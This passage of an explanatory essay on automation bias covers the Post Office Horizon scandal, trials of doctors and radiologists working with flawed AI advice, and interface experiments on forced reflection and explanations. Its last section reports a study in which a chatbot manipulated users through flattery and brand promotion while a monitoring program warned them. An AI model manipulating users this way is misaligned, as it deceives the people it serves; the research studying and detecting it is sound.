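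The presumption also relies on the wrong statistic, the computer's general reliability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12,000 branches close their accounts every month and a fault creates a serious false shortfall in one account out of 2,000. Horizon would be right 99.95% of the time but would still produce 72 false shortfalls a year. If 72 sub-postmasters also stole money that year, half of the serious shortfalls would be false. General reliability is therefore weak evidence about the unusual cases that reach a court. Patriot had the same problem when nearly every aircraft in the sky was friendly.

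How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is less clear. Nick Wallis, a journalist who has followed the scandal for years, writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to his knowledge, nobody quoted it in a sub-postmaster's case. It may still have influenced what lawyers thought they had to prove. The old rule, section 69, was not a strong safeguard either. In 1993 the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and Fujitsu's employees were willing to vouch for Horizon in court. Bringing the rule back might have produced little more than another signed statement.

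### The call for evidence and what followed

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. It asked whether prosecutors should have to show that software was working, and which evidence such a rule should cover. The scope matters because text messages come from a computer, as do figures calculated by software, and requiring proof for every text message could slow down many trials. The call closed on 15 April 2025.

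Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law themselves, proposing in February 2026 to restore section 69. A month later they replaced this proposal with a more flexible amendment, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. That would deal with most of the worry about text messages, since the parties seldom dispute that a phone recorded them correctly. The amendment would also require rules giving defendants a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. Parallel Parliament records Baroness Kidron asking how a defendant could do so without proper access to the system, a problem that an amendment on admissibility can't solve by itself.

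The sponsors withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, expecting the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made that June, contains nothing on computer evidence. In early September, the ministry's page for the call for evidence still showed no response. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

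### Over-reliance or concealment

There is a good case that the scandal had little to do with cognitive bias. DIGIT reports that the government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* reports the ministry's warning that new evidence rules would not stop people from intentionally withholding evidence.

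Several facts support this view. In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed the receipts and payments mismatch and recorded the risk that publicity could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. That October, a jury that had not heard about this fault convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped most prosecutions, but the people already convicted did not see the barrister's advice until 2020. The Post Office also had money and its reputation at stake, and it benefited whenever a sub-postmaster paid a false shortfall.

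But concealment worked only because other people trusted the computer. Judges and juries had no stake in Horizon's reputation, yet they convicted defendants on its figures, often with no proof that the missing money had gone anywhere. Many investigators and prosecutors may also have believed what colleagues and Fujitsu told them. Self-interest and over-reliance can reinforce each other, because an investigator who doesn't want to find a fault has another reason to accept a record that seems authoritative.

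The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office had maintained a fiction that its data were accurate. His wording leaves open whether employees concealed errors they knew about or relied too heavily on the system. His first volume mainly covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. It was still the only volume on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website in July 2026, so he had yet to publish his full account of who knew what. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, the police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

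On the present evidence, over-reliance on the computer better explains what the courts did and many of the early cases, while concealment better explains what senior people did once they had specific warnings. Teaching investigators about automation bias could have reduced over-reliance, but it would not have stopped anyone from hiding a known fault. An independent prosecutor could have helped with both problems if Fujitsu had been required to hand over its fault records.

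## Doctors using AI for diagnosis: training, confidence signals and reading procedures

Unlike a sub-postmaster who doubted Horizon, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually overrule it, because the decision is hers. Her main difficulty is noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested whether training or a signal from other AI models helps, and what happens when a screening programme changes the order and number of readings.

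### What twenty hours of training left undone

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran two trials with doctors who had taken a course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, held between June and August 2025. The 44 participants had spent 20 hours learning what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

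Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case or use only their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

*Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's registration, explains the scoring. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Markers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave doctors with error-free recommendations an average of 84.9% and the others 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

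These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors. The drop may have been larger among doctors who read the recommendations, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

So doctors with 20 hours of training remain susceptible to wrong advice. The trial doesn't measure the training's effect, however, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 25. To find out, researchers would need to give flawed recommendations to some doctors and sound ones to others, in both a trained and an untrained group, and compare how much the flawed ones lowered each group's scores.

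The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. A doctor who spots an error and discards the recommendation has to solve the case herself, while a doctor in the other group has a good answer in front of her. The first doctor would probably score lower even if the error never misled her.

That help can improve diagnosis considerably. In another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use language models diagnosed cases with or without one. Those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The two trials differed in how doctors used the model, so we can't subtract one result from the other. But 27.5 points is close to the 28 points by which each flawed recommendation may have lowered scores, so bad advice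 may have been little worse than no advice.

In the trial with 58 doctors, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the doctors evidently failed to benefit from some of its good output. A course that only made them more suspicious of the model could have widened that gap.

### A traffic light based on three models

In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to show doctors which recommendations needed a closer look. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour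 for each recommendation.

The trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, sets out how the signal works:

1. Three models each rate their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.
2. The software takes the mean of the three ratings.
3. It compares the mean with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. A lower mean gives a red light, a higher one gives orange, and only a mean of 100% gives green.

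Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark accuracy is 85%.

| Ratings from the three models | Mean | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 40 | 75 | Red |
| 100, 100, 60 | 87 | Orange |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

The strict rule for green makes false reassurance less likely. But the mean can hide disagreement, as in the second row, where one model's certainty rating is very low and the light is still orange. If two models give the maximum rating, the third rating has to fall below 55 before the light turns red. Using the lowest rating instead of the mean would reveal such disagreement but cause more false alarms.

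Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the preprint's abstract, so the true benefit could be very small or quite substantial. Because the doctors saw either both signals or neither, the trial can't separate their effects. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it could only shift a doctor's threshold for accepting recommendations, as a general warning does. The colour varies from case to case and could help doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones.

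#### Where the gain came from

The abstract gives only one average for all six cases, so it is unclear whether doctors improved on the wrong recommendations, the right ones or both. They might have gained 15 points on the cases with wrong recommendations and nothing on the others. They might have gained on both, if an orange or green light encouraged hesitant doctors to accept good advice. Or they might have caught many more errors but also rejected more sound recommendations. The researchers planned to compare the effect across colours, which would partly answer this question.

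The answer matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, presumably far more than in a hospital that chose its software carefully. Suppose the signal raised doctors' scores by 20 points on wrong recommendations and lowered them by 5 points on right ones. In the trial, it would raise the average score by 7.5 points, almost exactly the observed result. In a hospital where 5% of recommendations were wrong, the same signal would lower the average score by 3.75 points, though it might still be worth having if missed AI errors did far more harm than other mistakes.

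#### When the models share an error

One of the three planned raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model behind ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and might well rate them highly.

The other two models can fail in the same way if they were trained on similar texts, or if a case has a misleading feature that leads all three to the same wrong diagnosis. They would then rate the wrong recommendation highly, and the doctor would see orange or even green. She could be worse off than with no signal, because the recommendation would seem to have passed an independent check. The paired pilots in the flight simulator had a similar problem, because both relied on the same display.

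Averaging several models is therefore most useful against mistakes that only one of them makes. Planted errors are an easy test of this, and a hospital could run a harder one before showing the coloured signal to doctors. It would take past cases whose correct diagnosis is now known, find those the model got wrong without a planted error, and count how often the signal turned red.

### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

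In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the Cologne radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggested three safeguards: displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. He had just published an experiment that many later discussions of automation bias in medicine cite.

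In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and assign each to one of the BI-RADS categories, the standard categories radiologists use to describe findings and decide on the next step. Each image came with a category that appeared to be suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

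| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups' accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still misread most of the images. A department head who looked only at cases where the AI was right could not tell which radiologists were able to catch its mistakes.

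Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Too high a category can lead to unnecessary tests, and one that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

The percentages don't carry over to a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists react to advice they believe comes from AI. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also very high. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare these results with reading without AI. The 12 images may have been difficult anyway, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong suggestions worsened the results.

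#### What changes when the AI shows nothing

A later pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

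On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is stronger evidence of automation bias than the Lahore or Cologne results, because the same readers had found many of these cancers on their own. The misses with AI were omission errors, in which the absence of a mark seems to have reassured the readers.

Even when the AI wrongly marked healthy breasts, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21% without it. The scores may explain this, because readers apparently took a low score next to a mark as a sign that the finding was probably harmless. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six without AI to two with it.

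With AI, readers became less inclined to call something cancer, which hurt them on cancers the AI had missed and helped them on the false alarms. This looks like a change of threshold. Eye-tracking suggests that inattention played only a small part. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes came to rest on the images 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, a difference that seems too small to explain losing nearly half of the detections.

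Only ten readers took part, and all of them read without AI first, so some of the change could have come from the order of the two rounds. Chen's team advises developers to reduce missed cancers without adding more marks, since images with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for images with none. These aims partly conflict, because a tool that marks anything faintly suspicious will miss fewer cancers but add more marks.

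#### When the AI's answer appears

The timing of an AI's recommendation may matter as well as its display. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. Doctors deferred especially strongly when an explanation from a language model came first. The researchers had not expected to see the effect so clearly in experienced clinicians.

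If the AI is better than the doctor at diagnosis, showing her its answer first could improve her decisions on average, because she would defer to it more. But it also makes her less useful as a check on the AI. A hospital has to decide which of these roles matters more, and it can then choose whether she sees the AI's answer before or after making her own diagnosis.

### Reading procedures as an organizational choice

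European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Some also hold a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases and decide whom to recall for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and programmes struggling to find enough radiologists.

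The programme's managers can introduce an AI system at several points in this work, and their choice determines what a radiologist knows when she looks at an image. The trials below used different arrangements.

| Procedure | Who reads | What the radiologist sees of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | Two radiologists | Nothing |
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist for lower AI scores, two for the highest | Marks on suspicious areas |
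| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Radiologists and AI, independently | Nothing during the reading |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist | The AI's findings, as support |

ScreenTrustCAD dealt with reliance most directly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read the images without knowing the AI's results. Automation bias could therefore arise only later, at the consensus conference. A case went to the conference if the AI's score exceeded a set limit, even if no radiologist had selected it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

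Hiding the AI's output also has drawbacks, because the radiologist gets no help finding small abnormalities and someone has to resolve the disagreements afterwards. In AI-STREAM, detection was 13.8% higher when a single radiologist could see the AI's findings than when they could not, and recalls did not change significantly.

#### MASAI's final results

In MASAI, the largest randomized trial of AI in cancer screening, researchers assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and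 over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

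| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the amount of screen reading by 44%, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

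The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met the criterion. The trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers, although news reports emphasized the 12% reduction, because a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

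The higher sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so many of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light in that time. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

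#### What MASAI shows about reliance

MASAI compared two whole procedures, with real patients and the AI's real error rate, so its results include any harm from radiologists relying too much on the software. A screening programme with similar conditions can conclude that any automation bias did not make the new procedure worse overall than the old one by more than the accepted margin. This is more useful to a manager choosing between the two than knowing how radiologists respond to 12 wrong suggestions in a laboratory.

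But the totals don't reveal how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes. An interval cancer in the AI group could have any of several histories:

- The software gave the image a low score, and the only reader saw nothing wrong although the cancer was visible.
- The software marked the cancer, and the radiologists dismissed the mark.
- Nobody could have seen the cancer at the time.

The first history would suggest an omission error and the second under-reliance, while the third involves neither. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. If that held in the AI group, they could have spotted roughly 16 to 25 of the 82, but the trial's published totals don't show how many of these had the first history and how many had the second.

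The results do show that radiologists didn't simply recall every woman with a high score. About a tenth of examinations, from around 5,300 women, scored 10. Even if every cancer in the AI group was among them, more than nine in ten of these women had no cancer. Radiologists wrongly recalled about 1.5% of all healthy women, or roughly 800, so they must have cleared most of the healthy women who scored 10.

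There is no similar check on the low scores. A radiologist who only glanced at these images would still be right almost every time, and the few cancers she missed would be hard to tell from cancers that nobody could have seen. She also has a reason to read less carefully if she knows that images assigned to a single reader have lower scores. To measure whether radiologists read these images less carefully, a programme could ask them to record their own reading of a random sample of images before the AI's output appears, or have a second radiologist reread a sample of the low-scoring ones.

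We also can't tell which part of the procedure produced the result, because the researchers changed the number of readers and added marks to the images at the same time. Perhaps the marks helped a great deal and the loss of a second reader did some harm, or perhaps a second reader adds little on low-risk images.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Their experience is the most worrying limit for reliance, because Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists coped worst with wrong suggestions. A clinic that adopts the procedure because it can't recruit experienced staff would be changing one of the conditions under which it worked.

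### Finding polyps without AI after getting used to it

A procedure that depends on experienced doctors also has to keep them skilled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI once they had begun using it routinely. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

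Four Polish centres introduced AI tools for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

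The study was observational, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. Anything else that changed at the centres over those months could have contributed to the decline. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison centres that continued without AI.

Two other figures from the study are reasons for caution. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The centres had also become much busier, with nearly 1,400 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Doctors in a hurry may miss more adenomas whether or not they have used AI.

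Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. This would be closer to complacency than to a loss of ability, and might be easier to reverse.

Having doctors do some of their work without AI, as airlines need pilots to practise flying by hand, may not be enough to maintain their skills. The Polish centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, and doctors did nearly half of those in the second period without it. If the decline was real, unaided work alone did not prevent it, and doctors may also need to learn afterwards what they missed. MASAI's radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and the trial did not test how well they read without the software by the end.

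## Explanations, forced reflection and incentives: what interface experiments found

Experiments have mostly failed to confirm that explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. An explanation should help when, for example, a program recommends rejecting a loan because the applicant has no income, and the reviewer can see a salary listed on the application. But *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes earlier studies in which, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations made worse decisions on average than people working without the AI. In some studies, explanations may even have increased over-reliance.

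Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely study each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that opinion. In signal detection terms, such an explanation lowers the threshold for accepting a recommendation without making good recommendations easier to tell from bad ones.

### Making people think before they accept

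Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted these measures, called cognitive forcing functions, to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, a mistake that anyone could notice by looking carefully at the photograph.

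The researchers tried three forcing functions:

- **Answer first:** people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and only then its suggestion.
- **Request the advice:** the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

For comparison, some people had no AI, and others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Some of the second group also saw the AI's confidence level when it was uncertain.

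| | No AI | Explanation only | Explanation and forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best complete swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

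Forcing functions reduced over-reliance on the AI from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the complete swap, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function still did much worse than people with no AI. None of the three functions worked significantly better than the others, and showing the AI's confidence was no better than showing the explanation alone.

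Over all questions, the forcing functions made no significant difference to performance. They raised it by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but a smaller loss when the AI was right seems to have offset most of this gain. The AI was right in three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 72% of these without a forcing function and about 67% with one. With these estimates, the signal detection formulas give a rise in d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5 and a rise in c from about −0.5 to −0.2. So the forcing functions seem to have made people somewhat better at judging suggestions and more reluctant to accept them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to reject a good one.

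People also found the interfaces with forcing functions more complex. They rated these interfaces slightly lower on trust and on how often they would like to use them, but these differences were not significant. Across the designs, however, higher trust and liking went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A developer who chooses the interface users say they prefer may therefore choose one with which they catch fewer errors.

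#### Who benefits from a forcing function

Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into a higher and a lower half by "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% in the higher half. In the lower half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing functions may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't.

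The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, success in finding the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half, nearly the same gain. Success in finding the complete swap rose from 2% to 11% in the higher half but only from 3% to 6% in the lower half. A result can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't really differ, especially when each has only about a hundred people.

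People who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often, probably because the other participants made more mistakes of their own and so gave answers that were neither the AI's nor correct.

### When checking is worth the effort

Buçinca and colleagues assumed that an interface has to push people into making an effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people will make that effort voluntarily when it is worthwhile. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants in total.

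On their account, a person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. She weighs, not necessarily consciously, the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. Earlier explanations may have failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's figures for each ingredient in a photographed meal is hardly easier than estimating the meal's nutrients yourself.

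Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes so that they could vary the effort the task took. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

#### One maze, four options

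An example with partly invented numbers illustrates the account. Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for each right answer and values her time at 20 cents a minute, the rate Vasconcelos and colleagues paid in most of the experiments. She solves a large maze in one minute. Checking a highlighted path takes her 12 seconds, and checking the same path in written directions ("left, up, right") takes 45 seconds. If she finds that the path crosses a wall, she solves the maze herself. She never makes a mistake when she checks or solves.

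| What she does | Expected bonus | Average cost of her time | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's exit | 40 cents | 0 | 40 cents |
| Solves the maze alone | 50 cents | 20 cents | 30 cents |
| Checks the highlighted path | 50 cents | 8 cents | 42 cents |
| Checks the written directions | 50 cents | 19 cents | 31 cents |

With the highlighted path, her best option is to check the AI's answer. The written directions contain the same information, but they take so long to follow that she does better by accepting the AI's exit. If the bonus were only 1 cent, accepting would also be better than checking the highlighted path. And if the maze were so small that she could solve it in a few seconds, she wouldn't need an explanation.

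We can write this as a rule. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, b the value of a right answer, k the cost of checking, and s the cost of doing the task alone. Checking costs k every time, plus s whenever she finds an error, and it earns her b in the cases where the AI was wrong. It is therefore better than accepting if

(1 − p)b > k + (1 − p)s, which is the same as b > k/(1 − p) + s.

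It is also better than doing every task alone if k < ps. In the example, she checks the highlighted path only if a right answer is worth more than 40 cents. That threshold would rise to a dollar if the AI were right 95% of the time, and to $4.20 at 99%. So the more accurate the AI is, the less reason she has to check any one answer, even though the remaining errors may be serious.

#### What people did in the mazes

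The results mostly fit the account. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in large mazes and made no difference in small ones, as the researchers predicted. They also expected it to help in medium mazes but found no clear effect. Written directions did no better than no explanation.

In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted path through the maze turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. They got no bonus for accuracy, so money can't have been their only reason to answer correctly. In the last experiment, 76 people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

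These results are good evidence against the idea that over-reliance is unavoidable. But a path through a maze is an unusually helpful explanation, because it contains everything needed to check the answer, and anyone can do the checking. A wrong diagnosis may come with reasons that are all true but leave out the one symptom that doesn't fit, and noticing the omission requires medical knowledge. The researchers also ensured that every wrong answer had a visible flaw in its explanation, which real AI systems don't guarantee.

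The practical lesson is to design outputs whose errors are easy to see. For example, a program that summarizes contracts could link each statement to the clause it is based on. A reviewer could then check a statement in seconds but would still have to search the contract for anything the summary left out.

### Newer tests of forced reflection

Later experiments with forcing functions on other tasks had less consistent results. Among the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, similar measures helped in seven, made things worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

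#### Predicting violence

Forced reflection failed most clearly in a psychiatry experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence. Three forcing functions did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition (cited in Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Watchdog*).

Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. In the meal experiment, an ingredient that the AI had overlooked was visible in the photograph, so a person who stopped to think could find it. But when someone is predicting whether a patient will become violent, often nothing in the file can settle the question. Making people think for longer doesn't help much if they have no way to find out that the recommendation is wrong.

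#### Reviewing an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer tasks. Some AI tools now present a plan of their steps, followed by a draft based on it. In the study, 214 people received five writing assignments, such as summarizing a news article or analysing product reviews, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated.

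Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then picked a step in the plan and described the AI's assumptions behind it. Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and the fourth did neither. Finally, everyone gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted error.

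People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who asked "what if" accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so this comparison doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than doing no exercise.

The researchers' second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. In it, the odds of accurate feedback after looking for assumptions were only 0.45 times the odds with no exercise. The planted errors also went with less accurate feedback in the raw results but more accurate feedback in the adjusted ones. One possible explanation is that accurate and inaccurate answers were coded the wrong way round in the second analysis. If so, the exercise helped considerably,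 and if not, it may have done harm. The paper's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" needs a correction or another experiment to support it.

Interviews with 12 other people are more informative about how the exercises worked. Several of them normally read the draft first and paid little attention to the plan. The exercises made them look at the plan, and they often went back to the source text, which some had barely read before. Rereading the source is useful because many errors are visible only when a reviewer compares the output with it. But one person said the "what if" exercise interrupted their thinking, and others found it hard work.

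Users' opinions were again a poor guide to which design worked best. In the main experiment, participants rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either alone, although it did not help them catch significantly more errors.

#### Withholding part of the explanation

Another approach is to leave gaps in an explanation so that people have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network of links with given lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

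Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution reduced it more. This fits the cost-benefit account, because a person can check a complete route by adding up the lengths, but has more work to do when part of the route is missing. Making people think is useful here only if they still have the information they need to check the suggestion.

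#### Warning people during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied manipulation rather than ordinary mistakes. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation for most participants.

| What participants received | Share of manipulative recommendations followed |
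|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| A warning when the program detected manipulation | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a required written response | 63.0% |

The simple warning reduced compliance by 18 percentage points. The warning that required a response produced a smaller reduction that was not significant, though the two warnings did not differ significantly from each other. Explaining the manipulative tactics beforehand had no significant effect. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it provided no evidence that the extra work helped.

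Participants could also mark any message they found manipulative, and 80% never marked one correctly. The warning therefore changed some people's behavior without making them noticeably better at recognizing manipulation. In the maze and meal experiments, by contrast, people had to find a specific error.

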